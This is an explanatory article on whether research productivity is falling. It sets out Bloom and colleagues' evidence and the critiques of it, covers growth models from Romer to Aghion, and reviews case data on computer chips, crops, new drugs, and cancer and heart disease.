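# Are ideas getting harder to find? Declining research productivity, the burden of knowledge, and growth under automated research

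## What it means for ideas to get harder to find

Economists use the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" to describe a pattern in research and growth. The United States spends many times more on research than it did in the 1930s, yet its productivity grows no faster, and lately rather more slowly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues named the pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, they wrote that ideas, "and the exponential growth they imply, are getting harder to find."

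The claim matters because economists credit new ideas with most of the long rise in living standards. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly a century and a half. If each unit of research now comes with less growth than before, the country can sustain that rate only by continuing to expand its research effort, with people or machines. But the claim depends on what counts as an idea and as a researcher, and some economists think ideas are as easy to find as ever but harder to turn into growth.

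### Why economists trace growth to ideas

An economy can raise its output by adding machines, but each additional machine adds less than the one before. A second computer on the same desk, for example, helps its user less than the first did. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the dispute in Asterisk magazine, argues that a country relying on machines alone would have to reinvest a larger share of its output every year to keep growing at the same rate, and would eventually need to reinvest more than it produced.

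So something besides the machines has to improve. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, identified this as the instructions for combining raw materials. A century earlier, people could make images with iron oxide only by using it as a pigment. By 1990, they were coating plastic tape with the same material to record films.

Instructions, unlike machines, are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them takes nothing away from anyone else's. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, doubling every input would have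 tripled the total storage it produced. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it explains how output per person can keep rising even when returns to machines alone diminish.

Skills and equipment do not work this way. Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. In the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, Jones (2023), one of the four economists who wrote the 2017 paper, points out that a million workers need a million computers, whereas one new idea, such as the spreadsheet, can serve any number of people. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person.

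An inventor can charge for a design even though it is nonrival. A patent on a widget stops other firms from making widgets, which gives the inventor a reason to pay for research. But other inventors can still read the patent application and learn something useful for designing what Romer calls a "wodget". Each design is therefore useful both for making a product and for later research.

Economists usually measure how fast an economy puts new ideas to use by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the equation Y = A × F(K, L), Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. Statisticians have figures for output, capital and labour, and they infer A from the output that capital and labour don't account for.

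Because TFP is a leftover, it reflects more than ideas. In Jones's toy economy, people make either steel or lattes, and TFP is highest when half of them make each. If nine-tenths make steel instead, TFP is 40% lower, even though people know just as much. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a long critique from 2021, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. They conclude that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. That seems too strong for trends over eighty years, in which one bad decade counts for less. Still, in their figures for Italy, TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970 although real output per person doubled, which makes it hard to believe that TFP always tracks technology even over half a century.

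### Romer's equation

An idea production function is an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. In Romer's version, the number of new designs each year is proportional to the research effort and also to the stock of designs already in existence. Dividing both sides by that stock leaves

growth of A = α × S

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant.

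Suppose α is such that 1,000 researchers make technology, A, grow by 2% a year. When A is 100, they add 2 points in a year. When A is 200, the same researchers add 4 points, because each of them works with twice as much knowledge, and at 400 they add 8. Technology keeps growing at 2% a year with no increase in the number of researchers. Doubling that number to 2,000 would permanently raise the growth rate to 4%.

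All of this depends on the assumption that a researcher's output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. Romer defended it by arguing that an engineer today may have no more schooling than one a hundred years ago, but can draw on every design problem solved since. That is a good reason to think the stock of ideas helps, but not that doubling it doubles what an engineer can do. Romer acknowledged this, writing that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the form partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing, though he left whether they were as an empirical question. By 2018 he had changed his view, saying in an interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues that the 1990 model predicted far too much acceleration as the number of researchers grew, and that there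 had to be some kind of diminishing returns.

Bloom and colleagues turned the equation into a test by rearranging it:

research productivity = growth of A ÷ S

If Romer's form is right, this ratio is constant and equal to α. If the ratio falls, the country has to keep adding researchers to keep growth steady. Economists write β for how fast the ratio falls as technology advances, and λ for how far extra researchers working at the same time add ideas instead of duplicating each other's. Bloom and colleagues set λ at one in their main results. Whether the ratio falls matters for policy because, if research productivity is constant, a permanent subsidy that enlarges the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. Most growth models published in the decade before the 2017 paper assumed constant research productivity.

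### Counting the researchers

To measure S in the test, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, for which they use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They use spending rather than a headcount because laboratories buy equipment and materials as well as people's time. The result, which they call research effort or the effective number of researchers, is the number of researchers the money could hire if it were all spent on wages.

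Dividing research spending by consumer prices, the more familiar way to correct for inflation, would give the wrong answer here. A laboratory that employs 100 researchers at $50,000 each spends $5 million a year. If technology doubles over some decades and wages double with it, while consumer prices stay constant, the same 100 people will cost $10 million. Dividing by consumer prices would make research appear to have doubled and, if growth has held at 2%, research productivity appear to have halved. But the team is fixed and growth is steady, exactly as in Romer's model. Dividing by the wage gives 100 researchers at both dates.

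In principle the wage also corrects for talent. If a field hires its best people first, later recruits should earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks talent closely enough for this to work. Steve Wozniak, who by his own account could design computers with half as many chips as the companies selling them used, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a degree earned $20,516. In their hypothetical case, ten such people leave the chip industry for software, and the industry replaces them with a thousand ordinary engineers at a fifth of the pay. Spending on salaries, and therefore measured research effort, rises twentyfold. The objection is serious for a single industry, which can lose its best people to another, but weaker for the economy as a whole, where those people are still doing research somewhere, though average talent may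 fall as research draws in more of the workforce.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers, because the benefits of research arrive over many years and the stock of knowledge it adds to also depreciates. If research effort grows at a steady rate and the benefits always arrive twenty years later, correcting for the delay multiplies research productivity by the same factor every year and leaves the trend unchanged. Depreciation is harder to dismiss. When weeds evolve resistance to a herbicide, chemists have to find a new one just to keep yields where they are, and that work never shows up as growth.

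### The unit of an idea

The choice of definition matters most in the numerator of the ratio, because ideas have no natural unit. Bloom and colleagues follow the usual practice in growth theory and define an idea as something that raises A by a fixed percentage. They could equally have defined it as something that raises A by a fixed amount.

For example, a team of constant size might add 2 points every year to a technology index that starts at 100.

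| Years elapsed | Index | Points added per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |

After fifty years the team is as productive as it was at the start if its output is measured in points, but half as productive if it is measured in percentage growth. To hold growth at 2%, its sponsor would need two such teams when the index reached 200 and four when it reached 400, so the number of teams would have to double every 35 years.

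American TFP looks a lot like this table. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, set it at 1 in 1947 and found that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year ever since, which was 2.45% at first and is a much smaller percentage now. A forecaster with data up to 1983 would have predicted the next 36 years far better with a straight line than with a constant growth rate. Philippon concludes that growth only seems to have slowed because it was compared with the wrong benchmark. That may be right about growth, but research productivity still fell. The number of American researchers grew many times over while the yearly gain in TFP stayed about the same, so output per researcher fell in absolute as well as percentage terms.

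For computer chips, whether research productivity rose or fell depends on the unit. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while research effort rose by a factor of 18. The percentage growth rate held steady, so research productivity measured by that rate fell 18-fold. But in 2014 the industry was adding over a million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, and Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity measured by transistors added rose about 64,000-fold. The natural unit depends on the engineering. A new layout that needs a tenth fewer components fits 11% more transistors on a chip, however many there were before, so a percentage suits it. In a wheat field, heavier crops might attract more pests, and each new idea might then add only a fixed number of bushels. Bloom and colleagues do not try to determine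 the natural unit for each case. They use growth rates for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine, an inconsistency their critics emphasize.

In 2017, Bloom and colleagues conceded that theirs was "clearly just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In their 2021 reply to Guzey and colleagues, they kept to that reading and added that cases of straight-line growth only strengthen it, because if research effort has to grow exponentially to produce even a straight line, exponential growth must be harder still.

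The economist Brad DeLong raised the same issue within weeks of the working paper, in a note of a few lines, *Should-Read* (DeLong 2017). He agreed that progress is getting harder on the proportional measure and asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" It did not surprise him that an innovation does less for people who are already much richer, though he ended by promising to think about it more. The proportional measure makes sense as a benchmark for whether living standards can keep compounding as they have since the nineteenth century, because that is a question about percentages, but it doesn't settle whether researchers are running out of things to discover.

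### Less growth, or fewer ideas

Two claims tend to travel together under the one slogan. One is that each researcher now yields less growth. The other is that each researcher now has fewer ideas. A simple identity connects them:

growth per researcher = ideas per researcher × growth per idea

Bloom and colleagues measure growth per researcher, which equals ideas per researcher times growth per idea. They define an idea as a fixed percentage gain, which holds growth per idea constant, so any fall in growth per researcher has to appear as a fall in ideas per researcher. If ideas were counted independently, the fall could appear in growth per idea instead.

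Plant breeders might produce a series of seed varieties, each better than the last, that farmers never hear about or think too risky to plant. Yields would stall, and the breeders' research productivity, measured by the method above, would collapse even though they had done their jobs well. Asterisk uses this case to argue that the fault may lie in markets. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two terms using 45 years of records on American firms, with patents as a rough count of ideas. They found that patents per unit of research had risen, while firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, had declined.

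*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, points out that anyone who hopes AI will revive growth by supplying more researchers should care which term is falling. If researchers are having fewer ideas each, a large supply of artificial researchers is just what the economy lacks. If the ideas are arriving and growth is not following, more researchers would mostly add to the ideas that firms are already failing to use.

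## The economy-wide record: more research, no faster growth

If research productivity is constant, as Romer assumed, a country with five times as many researchers should grow five times as fast. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) found that this prediction did not match the history of the industrial countries.

The number of American scientists and engineers engaged in research has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. If research productivity had stayed constant, an economy growing at 2% a year at the start would have ended up growing at 10%, doubling its income every seven years. But American growth stayed about the same, which implies by arithmetic that research productivity fell to about a fifth of its starting level. Anyone who maintains that it stayed constant has to argue that the statistics measure the wrong growth or count the wrong researchers.

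The number of researchers grew partly because the population grew and partly because a larger share of workers went into research. Jones (2002) put the share of American workers in research and development at about 0.25% in 1950 and more than 0.75% in 1993. The share of American adults who had finished high school also rose, from less than 25% in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993. In almost any theory of growth, such increases raise incomes, so growth should have been unusually fast while they were happening. Neither share can rise forever, so even the steady growth of those decades depended partly on increases that will stop.

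Jones's solution was to change Romer's model so that each researcher adds proportionally less as technology advances. Research still drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and so ultimately on population growth, which policy hardly affects. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

### The American series since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues repeated Jones's comparison over a longer period. They measured growth as average TFP growth by decade, using official figures for private business from 1950 and the economic historian Robert Gordon's estimates for the 1930s and 1940s. The official statisticians treat research as capital and subtract its contribution before they calculate TFP. Bloom and colleagues added that contribution back because they wanted to measure it.

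*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research effort by dividing investment in "intellectual property products", taken from the national accounts, by the wage of college graduates. Most of this investment is research and development, but it also includes software, films, music and books. The broad definition makes little difference, because a count of American researchers rises in much the same way.

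Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort in the United States rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort over the same period to keep growth constant.

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from rising research effort. If TFP growth had stayed at its 1930s rate, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8 (41 ÷ 23). Economists disagree about whether the weak growth since the mid-2000s is temporary, but most of the fall would remain even if growth fully recovered.

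The fall was uneven, however. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold decline between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only a 1.7-fold decline between the 1980s and the 2000s. Research productivity even rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. Since the 1980s, research productivity has fallen at about half the long-run pace, so the 13-year figure describes the whole period better than its last two decades.

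The size of the fall also depends on the wage used to measure research effort. If the average graduate has become less able as more people go to college, pay for a given level of ability has risen faster than the statistics show. To allow for this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) added one percentage point a year to wage growth in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, which slowed the decline in research productivity to 4.1% a year. Using output per person instead of the wage gave 4.4%. At 4.1% a year, the fall since the 1930s would be about 20-fold instead of 41-fold. If duplicated work means that a 1% rise in effort produces only 0.75% more ideas (λ = 0.75), the fall is about 19-fold.

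These adjustments only halve the result, and a few years of fast growth could not reverse it. The whole decline between the 1980s and the 2000s came from rising research effort, so even with no further increase in effort, TFP would have to grow 1.7 times as fast as it did in the 2000s to bring research productivity back to its 1980s level.

Growth in a single year is a poor guide to research productivity. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) gives early estimates that labour productivity grew in most member countries in 2025. Labour productivity is output per unit of labour, so it also rises when firms buy more machines. In the European Union, its growth rate rose from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025. Dividing those rates by research effort would suggest that European researchers became about seven times as productive in one year.

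### Germany, China and Japan

The economists Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method to firms in Germany and China, and describe the results in the OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* They divided each firm's growth by its research effort, averaged the figures over ten years, and compared one decade with the next. They measured growth in sales, employment, stock-market value and sales per worker.

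In Germany, research effort rose by 3.3% a year between 1992 and 2017, and research productivity fell by 5.2% a year. That decline almost equals the American figure, which is partly a coincidence because the American figure compares research with TFP for the whole economy, while the German one compares it with the growth of individual firms. When Bloom and colleagues studied American firms in the same way, they found a faster decline, averaging about 9% a year.

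The Chinese decline was much steeper. Listed firms increased their research effort by 21.9% a year between 2001 and 2019, while their research productivity fell by 23.8% a year, halving about every three years. This probably reflects catch-up growth more than new ideas becoming harder to find. In the early 2000s, Chinese firms could grow quickly by imitating technology from abroad, which takes few researchers. When Boeing and Hünermund compared only 2010–14 with 2015–19, the decline was 7.3%, much closer to the figures for Germany and the United States.

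Both samples include only firms with records in two consecutive decades, which left 1,121 of the nearly 65,000 firms in the German survey and 516 of 3,947 in China. The method therefore follows firms as they age, and a firm's growth may slow with age even if research across the economy is as productive as ever. The method also counts growth from taking a rival's customers as a return on the firm's research, even though the economy gains nothing.

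The evidence for Japan is more mixed. In *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) found in industry data that research productivity fell from one decade to the next in many advanced countries. They also found that research still raised productivity in Japanese manufacturing, and they concluded in their Japanese-language summary that there was no evidence of a marked decline in Japan. Miyagawa later reported in an OECD essay that Japan's research productivity did fall between the 2000s and the 2010s. A surge in research spending is unlikely to explain that fall, because Japan had kept its spending at about 3% of GDP for some time.

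### Growth from other causes, and research from other countries

TFP growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, cited in Clancy's review for the OECD, attributed part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often between places. Weaker competition or a slower spread of new methods between firms could also reduce TFP growth.

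But these causes would have to be enormous for research productivity to have stayed constant. If new ideas raised TFP by 2% a year in the 1930s, then with 23 times the research effort and constant research productivity, they would now raise it by 46% a year. Other forces would have to cancel about 44 percentage points of that each year to keep measured growth near 2%. Vollrath's causes can explain much of the 1.8-fold slowdown in growth, but not why growth failed to rise 23-fold.

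This calculation measures growth per researcher, not ideas per researcher. It does not rule out the view of Fort and colleagues that research yields as many ideas as before and that growth has weakened for other reasons.

A different complaint is that the series counts only American research, although American firms use ideas from all over the world. Counting foreign researchers leaves the decline in research productivity about as large, or makes it larger. The United States accounted for about a quarter of world research spending in 2018, and China for nearly as much. The American series would overstate the increase in effort behind American growth if foreign research had been growing more slowly than American research, but foreign research has grown quickly. Bloom and colleagues report in their online appendix that the number of researchers in OECD countries has risen 3.4-fold since 1981.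 With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year.

### More products instead of harder ideas

Jones treats the economy as if all its researchers were improving a single product. In the late 1990s, several economists pointed out that a larger economy also makes more kinds of product, so research productivity could be constant for each product even while it appears to fall across the economy. *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) was the first paper to make this argument, and Peretto, Howitt, and Dinopoulos and Thompson developed other versions.

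In a simple version of their argument, ten researchers can improve any one product by 2% a year, indefinitely. When the population doubles, the numbers of researchers and products both double.

| | Before | After the population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Products | 100 | 200 |
| Researchers per product | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly improvement in each product | 2% | 2% |
| Yearly improvement per 1,000 researchers | 2% | 1% |

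Someone who looked only at national totals would conclude that research productivity had halved, even though every team was as productive as before. In that case, Jones's conclusion about research would be wrong although all his facts were true.

The number of products grows because a larger market has room for more firms, and each new firm develops its own product to earn monopoly profits. Consumers like variety, so a larger population is better off, but existing products improve no faster. Jones (1998) noted in *Growth*, a review of these models, that population size matters in nearly all theories based on ideas. It changes either the growth rate or the level of income in the long run, and in the product-variety models it mainly changes the level.

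Peretto has pointed to a large literature in which the number of products grows roughly in line with population. But research effort has grown much faster than population. In the example above, if the share of workers in research also tripled, as it did in the United States between 1950 and 1993, there would be 6,000 researchers for 200 products. Each product would have 30 researchers and should improve by 6% a year. Since the 1930s, the American population has little more than doubled while research effort has risen 23-fold, so effort per product should be about ten times what it was. The product-variety argument can explain the part of the increase that came from population growth, but not the rest, unless the number of products grew far faster than the population.

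Research productivity fell even if nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new ones. In that case, the number of products takes the place of technology in Romer's equation, so the national totals are the right ones to use. Nationally, research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research into new products might be as productive as ever. This would fit the economy-wide record if a constant number of people had worked on new products while the whole increase in research went into improving existing ones, where returns are falling. They consider this unlikely, because it is hard to see why a growing population would keep that number constant when this was the one kind of research whose productivity hadn't fallen.

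Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, found that most of these models, taken literally, imply that a country could produce unlimited output in almost no time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. If ten researchers can improve a product by 2% a year and doubling the team doubles the rate, a country with 1,000 researchers and 100 products could drop half the products and improve the remaining 50 by 4% a year. With ten products the rate would be 20%, and with one it would be 200%. The models also assume that consumers will accept enough of the remaining goods in place of variety. Any government or large firm could have tried cutting products on a modest scale to speed up growth, and it seems implausible that all of them missed the opportunity.

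Young's original model avoids the problem because extra researchers on the same product soon add very little, which may well be realistic. Trammell doubts that any team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. His best guess is that progress gets harder as technology advances, and that this explains most, but not all, of the long fall in progress per unit of research.

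### Replacing exhausted products

Bloom and colleagues tested the product-variety argument directly by studying single technologies and firms. They found that research productivity was falling there too, which contradicts the assumption that ten researchers can go on improving a product by 2% a year for ever. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) revived the argument by accepting that every product runs out of improvements and adding that new products replace old ones. Camera makers, for example, developed simple box cameras into sophisticated film cameras until little was left to improve. The digital camera then opened up years of new work on sensors and software.

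In Aghion and colleagues' model, newcomers do research (inventing new products) and established firms do development (improving the products they have). They chose the parameters to match American data for 2015 to 2019. A new product starts at 87% of average quality, and its maker improves it by about 4.4% a year. Each year, the product has roughly a one in five chance of permanently running out of possible improvements. Its quality then stays the same while the average rises, and the product leaves the market once its quality is down to 87% of the average.

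About 40% of products are still improving at any time, each by 4.4% a year, which raises average quality by 1.78% a year. New products start below average quality, which subtracts 0.11 percentage points, and growing variety adds 0.33. Income per person therefore grows by 2% a year, even though research productivity eventually falls to zero for every product.

The model's forecast is much more optimistic than Jones's. If population growth falls from 1% to zero, growth in income per person falls only from 2% to 1.78%, whereas in a standard semi-endogenous model income growth eventually stops. Policy also matters more. A 10% subsidy for development raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point. Aghion and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not precise estimates.

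The model depends on the assumption that a fixed amount of labour can always invent a new product whose quality is a fixed fraction of the average. When average quality doubles, the same number of researchers can invent a product twice as good. This is close to Romer's original assumption, but applied to inventing new products rather than improving old ones. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the model reverts to a semi-endogenous one.

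They support the assumption with a study of American factories, in which newer cohorts of plants were more productive than older ones had been. This is evidence that newcomers benefit from earlier knowledge, but not that designing a new plant takes no more research than it used to. They also cite Klenow and Li, who found that revenue per firm rises with productivity and inferred that the cost of starting a firm rises too. That is what we would expect if starting a firm took a fixed amount of labour at a rising wage, but it is indirect evidence about how hard invention is.

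The rising share of workers in research is also a problem for this version. Aghion and colleagues cite Laincz and Peretto, who found that the number of research workers per American firm has been roughly stable. Yet if the number of firms grew in line with population while the share of workers in research tripled, research workers per firm should have roughly tripled. In the model, the speed of improvement rises with the square root of the labour spent developing each product. With a third of today's labour per product, the products still improving in 1950 would have gained about 2.5% a year instead of 4.4%, and average quality would hardly have grown. But American productivity was growing at least as fast then as it does now. The model can fit both periods if products run out of improvements much faster now than in 1950, but that is another way for ideas to get harder to find.

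Slowing population growth will eventually help decide between the two theories, since economic growth should settle not far below its present rate if Aghion and colleagues are right and fade away if Jones is. But economies adjust so slowly that this could take decades.

Economists could learn more quickly by comparing successive products at the same age. If each new product restores research productivity to its starting level, makers of digital cameras should have needed no more researchers for a given percentage improvement in their first ten years than makers of film cameras did in theirs. If research is getting harder in general, each generation of products should need more researchers than the last. Studies that follow the same firms from one decade to the next can't settle this, because they leave out the new firms whose products are supposed to restore productivity.

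Studies of a whole field capture more than studies of a single technology, because they include new technologies as they arrive. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that each year of life saved took more and more research. This happened even though, as Clancy points out, doctors have moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy, gene therapy and mRNA vaccines, so research could have stayed equally productive by shifting from mature treatments to new ones.

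## Computer chips, crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and colleagues tested the product-variety argument on products with long records of both improvement and the research behind it. They studied computer chips, four American crops, new drugs, and the treatment of cancer and heart disease, along with a sample of publicly traded companies. In nearly every case, research effort rose much faster than the pace of improvement. But the fall in research productivity ranges from slight to several hundredfold, and much of that range comes from decisions about whose research to count.

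### Computer chips

Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, equals growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, so any change in research productivity in their main estimate comes from a change in research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on chips by the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, it multiplies the spending by the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 on this measure.

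Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold over 43 years, which means it halved about every 10 years, or declined by 6.8% a year. The decline was this steep because chip makers expanded their research so quickly, even though returns to research diminish less sharply in chips than in the economy as a whole.

Other ways of counting the research give very different numbers.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Years to halve |
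|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 |
| Every company weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 14.5 |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 12.3 |
| Main estimate, with half weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 9.1 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 5.1 |

Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the last two rows mostly reflect its growth from a small company into a large one. Bloom and colleagues also cut their main estimate of the rise in research effort from more than 75-fold in a January 2017 draft to 18-fold by September.

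The 8-fold figure seems the best of these, because the main estimate counts all of Intel's spending in both 1970 and 2010, though semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents to 8% between those years. An 8-fold fall means that research productivity halved about every 14 years. When Bloom and colleagues used TFP growth in chip manufacturing instead of the transistor count, they found a fall of between 5-fold and 11-fold.

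Guzey and colleagues tried to explain away the remaining 8-fold fall. They first supposed that companies have found twice as many uses for semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, so that only half of the remaining research is about fitting more transistors onto chips. That would leave a 4-fold fall. They then supposed that the typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best people moved into software. They calculated that this would cut ideas per person to a quarter, which would account for the rest of the fall. Lastly, they supposed that ageing, bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, which would mean that chip ideas have become twice as easy to find. They call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant.

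The assumption about new uses has some support. An engineer who had worked for two of the companies said that much of the industry's research goes into products such as amplifiers, power supplies and sensors, for which density hardly matters. In the main estimate, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but pay other companies to make them, contribute 102,000 effective researchers to the 2014 total, though weighting every company by its patents should already remove much of that number.

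Dividing by wages already corrects for part of the loss of talent. Guzey and colleagues point out that a new software engineer earned about $187,000 at Google and $102,000 at Intel, but Intel's lower pay also reduces its measured research effort. If bureaucracy has halved what each researcher achieves, research productivity has halved, though not because there was less left to discover. The assumption about bureaucracy is therefore not an objection to the measurement. Without the assumptions about talent and bureaucracy, research productivity still falls 4-fold.

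In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believed that the number of equally able researchers working on Moore's law had not risen between 1975 and 2005. That is a good defence of the direction of the result, but not of the number 18.

### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues measured output by the growth of yields per acre on American farms, after smoothing out the effects of bad weather. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. The researchers compared this growth with two measures of public and private research in the United States. The narrow measure covers only research on improving seeds through breeding and genetic modification. The broad measure adds research on protecting crops, such as work on herbicides and pesticides.

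| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort (narrow) | Fall in research productivity (narrow) | Rise in effort (broad) | Fall in research productivity (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | 52.2-fold | 5.3-fold | 12.0-fold |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | 18.7-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | rose about 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

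Dividing the rise in effort by the fall in productivity gives the change in yield growth. Yield growth fell by more than half for corn and by almost half for wheat, rose by a quarter for soybeans and nearly tripled for cotton. On the broad count, research effort on cotton increased by much less than yield growth did, so research productivity rose by 1.3% a year, the only rise among the eight crop series.

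The broad count is fairer because better weedkillers also raise yields, and the narrow count credits those gains to seed breeders while leaving out the chemists. On the broad count, research productivity fell by an average of about 3% a year across the four crops, less than half the average decline on the narrow count.

The research figures for each crop are rough. According to their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues had data on how companies divided seed research among crops for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. They had no direct data on how companies divided crop-protection research, so they averaged three related measures. For public research, they joined two series that overlapped in only one year, when one was about 60% of the other.

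Figures for American farming as a whole avoid the problem of dividing research among crops. In the appendix, an estimate based on TFP growth in agriculture and a cautious assumption about wages shows research productivity falling 2.7% a year between 1970 and 2007. An estimate that counts research worldwide instead shows it falling 4.5% a year between 1980 and 2010.

Guzey and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues measured yield growth in percentages, although yields have risen in roughly straight lines. The choice of measure matters much less for crops than for chips. Yields only about doubled, so a 1% gain at the end of the period added about twice as many bushels as at the start. Measuring in bushels would therefore cut each fall in the table by about half, from 12-fold to 6-fold for corn and from 3.8-fold to about 2-fold for wheat. Cotton on the broad count would still be the only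 series to rise.

They also raise a stronger objection, which is that pests as well as weeds develop resistance. Bloom and colleagues count the work of replacing old chemicals as effort in their broad measure, but they don't estimate the losses this work prevents, and they don't mention resistance in their reply.

Resistance could explain more of the decline in research productivity for wheat than for corn. If yields of both crops were growing by 2% a year in 1969, corn's actual growth rate would have fallen to about 0.9% by 2009. With constant research productivity and 5.3 times the effort, it would have been over 10%. To explain that gap, resistance would have had to destroy nearly 10% more of the crop each year than it did in 1969, which is hard to believe. For wheat, where effort only doubled, the gap is about 3 percentage points a year, and resistance could plausibly account for a good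 part of it.

### New drugs

For medicine as a whole, Bloom and colleagues counted the new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. These are drugs based on compounds the agency had not approved before. They measured research effort with an annual survey of spending by members of the American drug industry's trade association.

Research productivity in drug development fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, while effort rose about 9-fold. Approvals then recovered, and 2014 and 2015 were two of the best years on record. Bloom and colleagues report that effort rose 14.8-fold over the whole period. Research productivity ended the period about 5-fold below its 1970 level, a decline of 3.5% a year, or a halving every 20 years. The same calculation ending in 2007 would have shown a fall more than twice as large.

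Output here is the number of new drugs rather than the percentage growth in the number of drugs available. This makes the measured fall in research productivity smaller, because the same number of approvals each year is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock.

Counting approvals gives every drug equal weight, although only two or three of those approved in a typical year become commercial successes. The survey also omits research that foreign companies do abroad. A rising cost per drug doesn't necessarily mean that good compounds are scarcer, since companies may, for example, be repeating one another's failed research.

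### Cancer and heart disease

Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from particular diseases, to allow for how much a treatment matters. They multiplied the share of deaths a disease causes by the years of life a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. For example, if cancer caused a quarter of deaths, a typical victim lost 16 years of life and cancer's death rate fell by 2%, the fall would save 0.08 years per person, or 80 years per 1,000 people.

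"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on a disease by the number of scientific publications on it in PubMed, a medical database, because a long record of research spending by disease was not available. A narrower measure counts only publications that reported clinical trials. The cancer figures run from 1975 to 2006 and the heart disease figures from 1968 to 2011.

| Disease | Rise in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Rise in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
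|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

For all cancers together, research productivity per publication hardly changed. It rose by 0.4% a year when Bloom and colleagues set λ to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work. Publication counts are a doubtful measure of research effort because they exaggerate its growth if scientists now spread the same work over more papers.

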